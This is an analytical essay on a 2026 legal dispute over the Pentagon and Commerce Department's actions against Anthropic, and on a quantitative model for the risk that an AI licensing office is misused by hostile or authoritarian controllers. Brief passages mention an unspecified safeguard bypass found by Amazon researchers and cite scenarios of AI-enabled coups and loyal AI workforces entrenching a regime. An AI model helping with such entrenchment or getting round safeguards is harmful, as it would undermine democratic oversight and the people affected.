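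Supporters of the Pentagon make a simpler case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if it depends on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or shut off Claude once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the two restrictions existed only in the contract. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. He had also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The company believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI makes possible.

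Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California, where the law at issue was section 3252, a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin set aside the label under that law, ruling that it didn't fit a supplier that argues openly about contract terms, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. By then the Pentagon's lawyers had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. They also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban on doing business with the company. AP's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling. The Milwaukee Sun's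 *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported that Michael announced a week after the ruling that the company was still a supply chain risk.

The second law, which Congress passed in 2018, let him do so. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the label under that law by 2 votes to 1. The majority read the law to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.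 Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whether all this was misuse depends on the Pentagon's motive, which the two courts disagree about. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. On that view, the label is a policy people may dislike, but not misuse. Lin concluded that the Pentagon would not have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and had given the company a top-secret clearance, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

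Lin's explanation fits the sequence of events better, because someone who feared sabotage would probably not be finishing a contract with the suspected saboteur. But that doesn't make everything the Pentagon did misuse. Refusing to buy a product with unwelcome conditions is ordinary procurement, and Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so. The wider ban is much easier to classify as misuse, since forbidding a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work does nothing to protect a military system.

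### The order that switched off two models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different law against the same company. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on 30 June, after 18 days.

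The government acted out of a security concern. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to get around the models' safeguards, and Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The order came within about a day. Anthropic said in a statement that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. As of late July, it was unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding or whether Anthropic had had a proper chance to respond to it.

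Lutnick's department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, under which giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as exporting it. Rasser notes that lawyers have not settled whether those rules apply to a model that a foreigner uses over the internet, because the software never leaves the American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought the first legal challenge on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded every power the government could have relied on, and the legal question was still open a month later.

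The June order is harder to classify than the Pentagon's label. If the weakness was real and serious, Lutnick may have been a faithful controller using a poorly suited tool. If it was minor, he may have made an error or accepted one company's claim over another's. Rasser writes that an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, given how Pentagon officials had talked about Amodei in public. The test would be whether OpenAI or Google would have received the same letter on the same evidence, but the technical details of Amazon's finding were still unclear when Rasser wrote.

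Congress wrote none of these laws with AI safety in mind. The supply chain laws are about compromised equipment, and export law is mainly about goods and know-how that go abroad. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running.

### Patel's case against building a regulator

In March, three months before the June order, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew a general conclusion from the Pentagon dispute. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Patel, 2026) argues that a regulator built around AI risk would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Patel was not a neutral observer, since the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists him among those who filed a brief in support of Anthropic. But his argument would apply to any company and any president.

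Patel thinks the terms "catastrophic risk", "autonomy risk" and "threats to national security" can mean whatever a government wants. Officials could call a model manipulative if it tells users the administration's tariffs are misguided, or a security threat if it refuses to help with mass surveillance. If its makers trained it to have its own sense of right and wrong, officials could call that an autonomy risk.

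The court rulings support Patel on this point, because the company's conduct was the same in both cases and the outcome depended largely on the wording of the statutes. Lin could reject the label because section 3252 requires an adversary and something like sabotage. The D.C. Circuit could uphold the label because it read "manipulate" in the 2018 law so broadly that no bad intent was necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", point to deliberate deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind. The trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain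 about what might make them a risk.

But the rulings also show that careful drafting can restrain a government. Wiblin argues that asking for more or less government control is too crude, because it matters how the government gets involved, on what terms and to what end. He was responding to the charge that people who wanted government oversight of AI had no right to complain about the Pentagon, but his point applies here too. A law that lets an office refuse a licence only when a model exceeds a published score on a specified bioweapons test gives a despot much less room for misuse than a law about "catastrophic risk". Rasser's standardised evaluations would help in the same way. But Rasser also wants new legal authority for emergency measures, which is harder to limit by drafting because it has to cover dangers that nobody listed in advance.

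Patel next assumes that rulers will want control of AI more than almost anything else. He expects AI systems to do nearly all military, government and private work within twenty years, so whoever directs them would direct almost everything. For a nearer-term example, he turns to surveillance. He estimates that a cheap model could check one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and he expects that price to fall tenfold every year.

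This is plausible, but it makes adverse controllers more likely or more ambitious whether or not a regulator exists. A government that wants to watch its citizens needs cameras, data and a model. Patel himself points out that if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all refused to help, the government could use an openly available model a year or so later. He also lists other ways to pressure a company, such as permits for power plants, antitrust cases, and unspoken conditions in contracts with its suppliers. All of these increase the harm a ruler could do without the regulator.

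Wiblin cautions against treating such behavior as inevitable. Some commentators argued that no state would tolerate a private company with this much power, so Anthropic was foolish to resist. Wiblin replies that a government with that fear would have looked at the whole industry and asked Congress for new laws. Instead, the government singled out Anthropic and left alone competitors that had offered the Pentagon looser terms, although those terms would not make them any less powerful. Resistance also had some effect, since OpenAI and Microsoft both supported Anthropic's case against the label. A government that wants to control AI will therefore not necessarily succeed, though Wiblin was speaking in March, before the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon.

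Patel then points to how the government has already used old laws. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with two statutes that have nothing to do with AI, and the National Security Agency once read a law about records "relevant" to an investigation as permission to collect every phone record in the country. He asks why anyone would give officials who stretch laws this far a law aimed directly at AI.

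These examples are good evidence that officials will misuse a power they have, but weaker evidence that a new power would make things worse. They may even suggest the opposite, since a licensing office may add little if a president can already damage an AI company with a 1950 law about steel mills. Patel needs to show both that officials bend old laws and that they still want something from a regulator that those laws don't give them. He argues for the first claim in detail but mostly assumes the second.

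Rasser sees the misuse of old laws as a reason to build an institution. He anticipates the objection that industry would capture a new agency or politicians would bend it to their purposes, and replies that the June order shows what happens without one. Nobody had a trusted procedure for checking Amazon's claim or choosing a proportionate response, so an unverified report from one company led to the shutdown of another's products, which in Rasser's view is already capture. He is claiming that the marginal misuse from a well-designed agency could be negative, because the same officials would do less harm with it than without it.

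There are two problems with this. First, a new agency does not abolish the old laws, so unless Congress also requires the government to use only the new procedure, a bad controller can use whichever is more convenient. Anthropic, for example, defeated the label under one statute and still had it under another. Second, the Commerce Department already had its own AI testing centre in June, and the order went out anyway. Rasser could fairly answer that the centre was small and had no legal role in such decisions.

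The other problem is that officials can ignore procedures. Before using Section 3252, the secretary must find in writing that no milder measure would do and explain to Congress which ones the department considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the explanation, and Michael wrote the assessment himself while he was negotiating with the company. The safeguards did not prevent the label, but Lin had clear grounds for striking it down because officials had violated them. The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving and treated any failure to give Anthropic advance notice as harmless because the company got a chance to respond later. How well a structured process prevents misuse therefore depends largely on whether courts are willing to enforce it.

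Wiblin's reply shows that someone can support a power and object to its abuse without hypocrisy, but it doesn't address the planner's problem of deciding whether to create a power before knowing who will hold it. Most cities would still let the fire chief close streets, because corrupt chiefs are rare, drivers notice a closed street, and a crooked official has other ways to collect bribes. Those reasons may not apply to AI licences. Wiblin comes closer to the planner's problem when he suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits on military AI, because they could also bind a less scrupulous successor.

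Patel concedes that governments will regulate AI in some form and that regulation could help companies coordinate on safety. He says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a future ruler to misuse it. He suggests instead banning specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and passing laws against government abuse of AI. Such bans probably add little misuse, because a prosecutor has to prove that someone committed the banned act. They would not help much if the danger comes from the model itself and no user has broken a law.

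### What a licensing office would add to the old powers

A licensing office would add little to a president's ability to harm a company in some ways, because existing powers are already enough. The Pentagon can shut a company out of defence work, and it doesn't have to show bad intent until a higher court rules otherwise. It can also frighten customers without any legal power. Hegseth's ban on other business with Anthropic had no basis in law, but it stood for 27 days before Lin blocked it. In that time, more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Anthropic also alleges that officials phoned its customers and urged them to leave, which Ball considers very hard to challenge in court.

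The supply chain label had limits. Even under Hegseth's broadest version, Anthropic could still sell Claude to anyone who did no business with the military, and the Pentagon gained no say over how the company trained its next model. A licensing office would have power over both those sales and training, because every new model would need its approval. The office's marginal misuse looks large if the label is the only existing power it is compared with.

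The June order makes the power a licensing office would add look smaller. The order reached an ordinary commercial product, took effect almost at once, and came without a detailed explanation. A licensing office could hardly stop a model already on sale any faster. The order formally covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so Americans lost access too. If a company finds a way to separate them, an export order would no longer reach its American users, and a licensing office would then add the power to cut them off.

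An official can block a model less visibly before its release than after. In June, Lutnick had to sign a letter, customers noticed the loss, and one of them sued within two weeks. If a company needs approval before release, an official who wants to block a model can leave the application unanswered. The public will not miss a product it has never used, and the company may not be able to tell a deliberate delay from a backlog. Congress could limit this tactic by making approval automatic after a deadline, though a hostile official could then refuse every application on the last day.

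A licensing office could also make misuse harder to challenge. Anthropic won partly because the Pentagon's record was, in Lin's word, "slim". An office with hundreds of specialists and a laboratory could support the same decision with a long, partly classified technical report, and judges tend to defer to such expertise. The D.C. Circuit already deferred in April, when it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war. But a large staff also means that more people would have to go along with a false finding, and any of them might object or talk to the press.

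The pending cases will change these estimates. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyers argue the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If the full court leaves that ruling alone, and other judges accept that using a model over the internet can be an export, a future president will be able to do most of this damage without a licensing office. If Anthropic and its customers win, the existing powers shrink, and the office would account for more of what a bad controller could do. Planners who oppose the label should still hope for that outcome, but they would then have to raise their estimate of the office's marginal misuse.

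## How to calculate the misuse discount

The misuse discount combines three estimates: an institution's marginal misuse, the good it would do under a faithful controller, and the chance that its controller will be adverse.

### The basic sum

The planner lists the possible controllers, gives each a probability, and multiplies it by the difference the institution would make under that controller. The total is the institution's expected value:

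expected value = sum over all controllers of [probability × (world with the institution − world without it)]

This example uses invented numbers to calculate the misuse discount for a licensing office. One unit stands for the same amount of good or harm in every row.

| Controller | Probability | Difference the office makes | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful controller | 90% | +10 | +9 |
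| Hostile administration | 5% | −20 | −1 |
| Captured agency | 4% | −25 | −1 |
| Authoritarian successor | 1% | −200 | −2 |
| Total | 100% | | +5 |

It is often easier to merge the adverse controllers into one. Let q be the probability of an adverse controller, B the benefit under a faithful one, and H the marginal misuse, averaged over the adverse controllers according to how likely each is. In the table, q is 10%, B is 10, and H is 40 (4 units of expected harm divided by 0.1). Then:

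expected value = (1 − q)B − qH = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5

A planner who never asked about the controller would have credited the office with its face value, B, which is 10. The difference between B and the expected value is q(B + H). Dividing by B turns it into a share of the face value:

misuse discount = q(1 + H/B)

For the licensing office, the discount is 0.1 × (1 + 4), or 50%. The 1 represents the benefit lost under an adverse controller, and the 4 is H/B, the additional harm as a multiple of that benefit. If an adverse controller could only neglect the institution, H would be zero and the discount would equal q, here 10%.

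The break-even probability is the value of q at which expected benefit and expected harm cancel out:

(1 − q)B = qH, so q = B/(B + H)

If B is 10 and H is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. The office is worth having if the chance of an adverse controller is below 20%, and harmful on balance if the chance is higher.

Doctors use the same algebra when they must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient has the disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit to a patient who has the disease and H is the harm to one who doesn't. If a faithful controller takes the place of the disease, the formula gives the licensing office a threshold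 of at least an 80% chance of a faithful controller, or at most a 20% chance of an adverse one.

Only the ratio of H to B affects the break-even probability, so the planner doesn't need a unit of social good. The planner can instead ask how many years of honest licensing would make up for one year of abuse. Someone who answers four should accept the office if the chance of an adverse controller is no more than 20%. The limit falls to 10% for an answer of nine and 1% for an answer of ninety-nine.

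Merging the adverse controllers hides where the harm comes from. In the table, half the expected harm comes from the authoritarian successor, who has a 1% chance of taking over. Moving one percentage point of probability from the faithful controller to the hostile administration lowers the office's value by 0.3, while moving it to the authoritarian successor lowers the value by 2.1, seven times as much. A planner with little time for research should probably spend it on the authoritarian successor, even though that controller is the least likely.

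### Adding time

The longer an institution lasts, the more likely it is to come under an adverse controller. Suppose the licensing office starts under a faithful controller, and each year there is a 5% chance that control passes permanently to an adverse one. B and H are still 10 and 40, but are now yearly amounts. The planner counts a year as faithful only if the controller is still faithful at the end of it. The probability of this is 0.95 for the first year, 0.95² for the second, and so on.

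| Year | Chance that control is adverse by year's end | Expected value of that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | +7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 10% | +5.1 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 14% | +2.9 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 19% | +0.7 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 23% | −1.3 | 14.9 |
| 7 | 30% | −5.1 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 34% | −6.8 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 40% | −10.1 | −18.8 |

On average, about 14% of the first five years are adverse, and about 24% of the first ten. Since break-even is 20%, the office passes over five years and fails over ten. But the ten-year result is close. If the planner counted the year in which control changes as faithful, the share would be 19.7% and the office would just pass.

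The running total peaks after year four, so the office would do the most good if the law that created it expired then. An expiry date would also help with the problem Justice Gorsuch raised, that a president can veto a bill to take back a power. Once the power lapses, a president who wants to keep it needs a new law from Congress. But a faithful controller would also need a new law and might not get it.

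### If control can swing back

Few losses of control are permanent in a country with regular elections. Suppose that in any year under an adverse controller there is a 25% chance of returning to a faithful one, so that an adverse spell lasts four years on average. The adverse share then settles at a long-run level:

long-run adverse share = chance of turning adverse / (chance of turning adverse + chance of turning back)

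The long-run share of time the office is adverse is 0.05/0.30, or about 17%, and the share over the first ten years is only 13%. The office now passes however long it lasts. With a 5% yearly chance of turning adverse, it passes for any lifetime if the yearly chance of turning back is above 20%.

An institution does much worse if only one of two evenly matched parties would use it faithfully. In the long run, the other party controls it about half the time, so it is worth having only if a year of misuse does less harm than a year of proper use does good. When the faithful party regains control, it may restore less than the formula assumes if the institution has lost its staff. An authoritarian successor also lowers the chance of regaining control, because it tries to reduce that chance to zero.

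### If the benefits come early

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development as hardware spreads, algorithms improve, and developers release catastrophically dangerous models. Nobody may be able to tell when this loss is near, so Barnett wants governments to act soon. If this is right, much of a licensing office's benefit comes in its first years.

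Early benefits are safer because the faithful controller is more likely to be there to deliver them. But this helps less if the office stays open afterwards, because a later controller could still misuse it. For example, an office whose usefulness ends at Barnett's point of no return could still refuse licences to a president's critics for decades. In the version where control never swings back, suppose all ten years of benefit, 100 units, arrived in the first year. The expected benefit would be 95, but the expected harm over ten years would also be 95, leaving no net benefit. If the office closed after the first year, the expected harm would be only 2.

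Politicians may also deliver benefits early to make a policy hard for their successors to reverse. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) cites a suggestion by Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell that parliamentary majorities often do this, and organise the people who gain, for that reason. This tactic protects an institution from a successor who would starve it of resources, but it also makes the institution harder to get rid of if the successor would abuse it.

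### If the institution may not survive

The calculation so far assumes that the office lasts for the whole period, but many agencies are terminated. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 251 of the 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Over the roughly 6,500 agency-years in the data, the termination rate is a little under 4% a year. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found that only 27 of 421 US agencies had been terminated, which seemed to confirm the common assumption that agencies last forever, but his sample left out agencies created after 1923 and ended before 1973.

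In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) left out temporary agencies and found that an agency's risk of being abolished starts low, peaks at about five years and then mostly declines. They argue that politicians wait to learn how often a new agency will fail or defy them, because they can't know this in advance and abolishing an agency is very hard to undo.

In the 2002 study, the yearly risk also rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. If we ignore the other factors Lewis considered, the risk was about 3% a year under a friendly president and 5% under an unfriendly one. At 5% a year, more than four in five agencies would outlast an unfriendly president's four-year term. The risk was far higher when one party controlled both Congress and the White House as it created the agency,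 and the other party later controlled both.

If we put these rates into the ten-year example and treat unfriendly presidents as adverse controllers, the total rises from about −19 to about −6. Abolition helps because it takes the office away from some people who would misuse it. But an adverse controller who finds the office useful has no reason to close it. If faithful controllers still close it at 3% a year and adverse ones never do, the total falls to about −22, which is worse than if nobody could close it. A planner should therefore expect an administration that despises the institution to end it, but an authoritarian successor to keep it.

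The survival figures also depend on what counts as death. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ended if its former staff do the same work under a new legal entity, and sees such questions of definition as the main difficulty in the debate. Lewis counts the Interstate Commerce Commission as dead in 1995, although Congress gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. He notes that the federal government rarely gives up an authority. To estimate misuse, the planner needs to know how long the power lasts, because if Congress closed the licensing office and gave its veto to the Commerce secretary, a bad president could still misuse it.

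An agency can also stop working while it still exists in law. Carpenter and Lewis left out such cases, partly because they were rare, but they have become more common. *DOGE's Final Failure*, an early 2026 analysis in the newsletter Wake Up To Politics, describes the foreign aid agency USAID, which still exists in law. The Trump administration scrapped 83% of its contracts and dismissed or put on leave nearly all of its 4,700 employees. *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System* (Lewis 2026) lists five agencies that, in the first six months of Trump's second term, lost the quorum they need for important decisions, partly because he had fired commissioners legally protected from dismissal.

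Those firings cast doubt on a finding from Lewis's 2004 study. Lewis estimated that agencies whose heads served fixed terms had about a 35% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies, and that agencies exempt from White House budget review had a nearly 60% chance, compared with 20% for the rest. Lewis thought such agencies last because they stay close to what Congress wants. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a fixed term no longer stops the president from firing most regulators, so a new AI regulator probably can't count on the same advantage.

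Congress still protects agencies through the budget. Trump asked it to eliminate 46 programmes for fiscal year 2026, and it refused in 44 cases, according to Wake Up To Politics. An agency that keeps its legal authority and funding can lose its staff under one president and get them back under the next. The planner should count the years without staff as zero benefit and zero misuse, but should not treat them as the end of the institution.

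### If misuse can't be undone

This calculation assumes that the harm stops when the adverse controller leaves. The harm may continue if the controller uses the institution to stay in power permanently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes one way that AI could make this possible. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that the workforce always stayed loyal.

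In the version where control swings back, the office passes. But suppose the office also adds a 2% chance, in each adverse year, that the controller becomes impossible to remove, and that this would do 40 units of harm a year for a century, or 4,000 in all. That adds 80 to H, which rises from 40 to 120, and the break-even probability falls from 20% to about 8%. The office's ten-year adverse share is 13%, so it now fails.

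Permanent benefits should be counted the same way. If each faithful year also brings a 0.5% chance that the office prevents an AI disaster just as large and lasting, B rises by 20, to 30, and the break-even probability returns to 20%. Someone who argues against the office because tyranny might last forever also has to consider that an AI catastrophe might last forever. The result then depends on two very small probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

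### Three errors that change the result

A planner can do the arithmetic correctly and still count harm that would happen anyway. Suppose that without the licensing office, the same president would have caused 30 of the 40 units of harm blamed on it through contracts and export rules. H is then 10, the break-even probability is 50%, and the office's value at a 10% chance of an adverse controller is 8 instead of 5. The same mistake can inflate B. A disclosure law adds little while companies publish the same documents voluntarily, though it may add more if they stop.

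Another error is to treat the controller and the danger from AI as independent when they are correlated. Suppose slow and fast AI progress are equally likely. In the slow future, B is 2, H is 8 and q is 2%. In the fast one, B is 18, H is 72 and q is 18%. The averages are still 10, 40 and 10%, so a planner who multiplies averages gets 5 again. But the office is worth only 1.8 in each future, so its expected value is 1.8. The correction is to subtract the covariance of q and B + H, which measures how much the two rise and fall together and is 3.2 here.

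Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* gives reasons to expect them to rise together. With advanced enough AI, leaders could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to them, so they would no longer need human supporters for a coup. Senior officials might also get exclusive access to superhuman planning or cyberattack capabilities. But the link could instead be negative, as it may have been in 2026, when stronger models made a sceptical administration more interested in oversight. Swapping the example's two values of q, so that an adverse controller is less likely in the fast future, makes the office worth 8.2. The planner therefore has to decide whether the link is positive or negative before making the correction.

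The last error is to ignore the institution's own effect on who gains power. The basic sum uses the same probabilities with and without the institution. If the institution changes the chance of an adverse controller from q₀ to q₁, the formula needs another term:

expected value = (1 − q₁)B − q₁H − (q₁ − q₀)D

D is how much worse off the country would be under an adverse controller than under a faithful one if the institution didn't exist. Since this covers everything else a government does, D may be far larger than B or H. Suppose D is 200 and the office raises the chance of an adverse controller from 10% to 12%, perhaps because it gives the president's staff early access to models that nobody else has. The ordinary terms come to 4 and the new term subtracts 4, so the office's net value is zero.

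The effect can also be favorable. Forethought recommends sharing frontier AI systems among several parties so that no small group has exclusive access. If a testing institute gave Congress and the courts the same access as the White House, and this lowered the chance of an adverse controller from 10% to 8%, the institute's value with the same B, H and D would be 10, its full face value.

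## How likely an adverse controller is

The licensing example used an invented 10% chance of an adverse controller. For a real figure, hostile administrations can be estimated by counting elections, but there is almost no evidence on captured agencies. Some of the evidence measures the chance that an adverse controller takes over at some point in ten years, and some measures the share of those years in which one is in charge. The formula needs the share, which is smaller.

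### Hostile administrations

Most hostile administrations arrive when the presidency changes party, and those changes are easy to count. Suppose the US government had founded an institution at the end of every year from 1953 to 2016. In 62 of those 64 cases, the party that didn't hold the presidency at the founding took the White House within ten years. The exceptions are 1981 and 1982, early in twelve years of Republican presidents. Within five years, the other party took over in 44 of 69 cases (64%, founding years 1953 to 2021). On average, the other party held the presidency for 54% of the ten years after the founding. These periods overlap and contain only ten changes of party, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

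For the same founding years in Britain, the party leading the government changed within five years in 46% of cases and within ten years in 75%. Worldwide, incumbents lost about a third of elections in the 2000s. At that rate, the chance of at least one change is 56% over two elections and 70% over three.

A new party may still run the institution as its founders intended. There seems to be no standard count of how often new governments reverse their predecessors' technology policy, and the well-known American cases are mixed. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission adopted broad net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favoring some traffic. It repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, each time after the White House had changed party, and a court then struck down the restored rules. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office,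 but Biden had left Trump's 2019 executive order on AI in place.

Four of Biden's federal AI measures give a rough upper estimate. The Trump administration dropped the executive order and the proposed reporting rule, redirected the Chief AI Officers Council, and kept the testing institute under a new name. That is three reversals out of four, but people write more about reversals than about policies that continue, so 60% is probably a fairer upper estimate. For a lower estimate, Lewis's data on agency terminations imply that about one agency in five closes during an unfriendly president's four-year term. That figure includes some closures unrelated to hostility and misses cases where a hostile president starves an agency of resources without closing it.

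If 20% to 60% of presidents from the other party are hostile to a given AI institution, and that party governs 54% of the time, hostile administrations run it for about 11% to 32% of its first ten years. A president from the founders' own party can be hostile too, which would raise that share slightly.

Many of these presidents would only let the institution wither. The forecasts of more active misuse cover only the current administration. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, includes predictions from the Metaculus platform. In August 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that the White House would direct federal agencies to target at least three high-profile critics in 2027–2028, as it had already done in 2025–2026. These predictions aren't about AI agencies in particular, but a president who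 uses other agencies this way would probably do the same with an AI regulator, which would be just as easy to direct after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### Authoritarian successors

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 of 179 countries as moving away from democracy at the end of 2025. Its figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that combines ratings from thousands of country experts. A country counts if small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies, a change V-Dem calls a breakdown. The list is broad and includes the United Kingdom, largely because freedom of expression and the media declined there.

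A ten-year probability also has to take account of the democracies that did not decline. In a policy brief for the V-Dem Institute, *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (2025), Nord and Lindberg report that 54% of democracies had no such decline between 1994 and 2023. Of the 49 declines whose outcome was known, 41 ended in breakdown. If the risk was the same in each of the three decades, then:

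chance that a decline starts within ten years = 1 − 0.54^(1/3) ≈ 19%

chance that a decline starts and ends in breakdown = 0.19 × 41/49 ≈ 16%

Another 15 declines were still under way in 2023. If all of those countries stayed democracies, the result would be 12%. Some breakdowns would also come after the ten years. But the risk may be rising. *How democracies prevail* (2021) found that democracies have become substantially less resilient since the end of the Cold War.

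Just over half of the breakdowns since 1994 ended in a return to democracy, but most of these recoveries were short. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, found that nearly 90% of the countries that returned to democracy after 1994 failed to keep their recovered level for five years. Only Mali and Malawi kept it that long, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. According to the V-Dem Institute brief, no country except possibly Bolivia has regained its earlier level after a decline that lasted more than a decade. A planner should therefore treat roughly half of these breakdowns as close to permanent and expect many of the others to recur.

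The average democracy may be a poor guide to the United States. The US score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which adds checks on the executive and civil liberties to the electoral measure, fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues now include the country among the 44. Other raters also report a decline. Freedom House's score for the country fell from over 90 out of 100 to 81 in the decade to 2025, according to *U.S. democracy ratings hit new lows as public dissatisfaction grows, report finds* (2026).

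If the United States is already in decline, the 16% is far too low. The relevant rate would be the share of declines that led to breakdown, which is 15 of 28 for current declines or 41 of 49 for past ones. But V-Dem still classifies the country as a democracy, and the electoral part of its score has held steady. This is weak evidence, because V-Dem reassesses elections only in election years and the 2025 score reflects the 2024 vote. The V-Dem Institute brief also lists the United States, with Brazil and Poland, among countries that had recently stopped a decline before it became a breakdown. It says that a strong judiciary and long democratic experience make breakdown less likely. The United States has the experience, but UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports that federal judges, elite lawyers and law professors gave the rule of law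 its worst assessment in at least a decade.

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists to forecast the American system directly. They divided 100% among four descriptions of the country in 2032. On average they gave:

| The United States in 2032 | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Free and fair elections, strong checks on those in power | 24% |
| Free and fair elections, moderate checks | 41% |
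| Unfair, tilted elections and weak checks | 27% |
| Leaders who cannot be voted out and face no real checks | 8% |

On a strict reading of "authoritarian successor", only the last row qualifies, and the probability is 8%. A loose reading also includes a government that tilts elections in its own favor, which raises the probability to 35%. But 41% of the same experts said that unfair elections and weak checks best describe the United States today, so on the loose reading they would be saying that an authoritarian government is already in office.

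Bright Line Watch notes that experts' past forecasts were too pessimistic, which suggests the risk is lower than these numbers imply. But the forecasts run only to 2032, six years away, and an institution founded in 2027 has to last ten years, which suggests the risk is higher. Much also depends on who wins the 2028 election. In July, the experts rated American democracy at 60 out of 100. They expected a rating of 49 in 2032 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins, 67 if another Republican wins, and 72 if a Democrat wins.

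### The dispute over measuring democratic decline

V-Dem's scores rely on expert judgment, and experts may have become more pessimistic as news about threats to democracy increased. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at facts that need less judgment, such as whether ruling parties lose elections. They found no decline in electoral competition over the past decade. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they ask their critics why leaders who have supposedly weakened people's rights are not staying in power longer.

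In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of them from V-Dem, looked for signs that experts had become more pessimistic. If experts everywhere had become harsher, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries declined significantly, 11 improved, and more than 100 showed no significant change. More pessimistic experts should also have lowered the scores they had given for earlier years, but fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any such score in 2019 or later, and their changes had no consistent direction.

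These tests make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule it out. Knutsen and colleagues concede that their statistical model probably could not correct for the bias that Little and Meng suspect, in which all of a country's experts become stricter together. Their criticism of the rival method, which relies on easily observed facts, is more persuasive. Successful modern autocrats avoid blatant acts such as stuffing ballot boxes, so that method may miss much of what they do.

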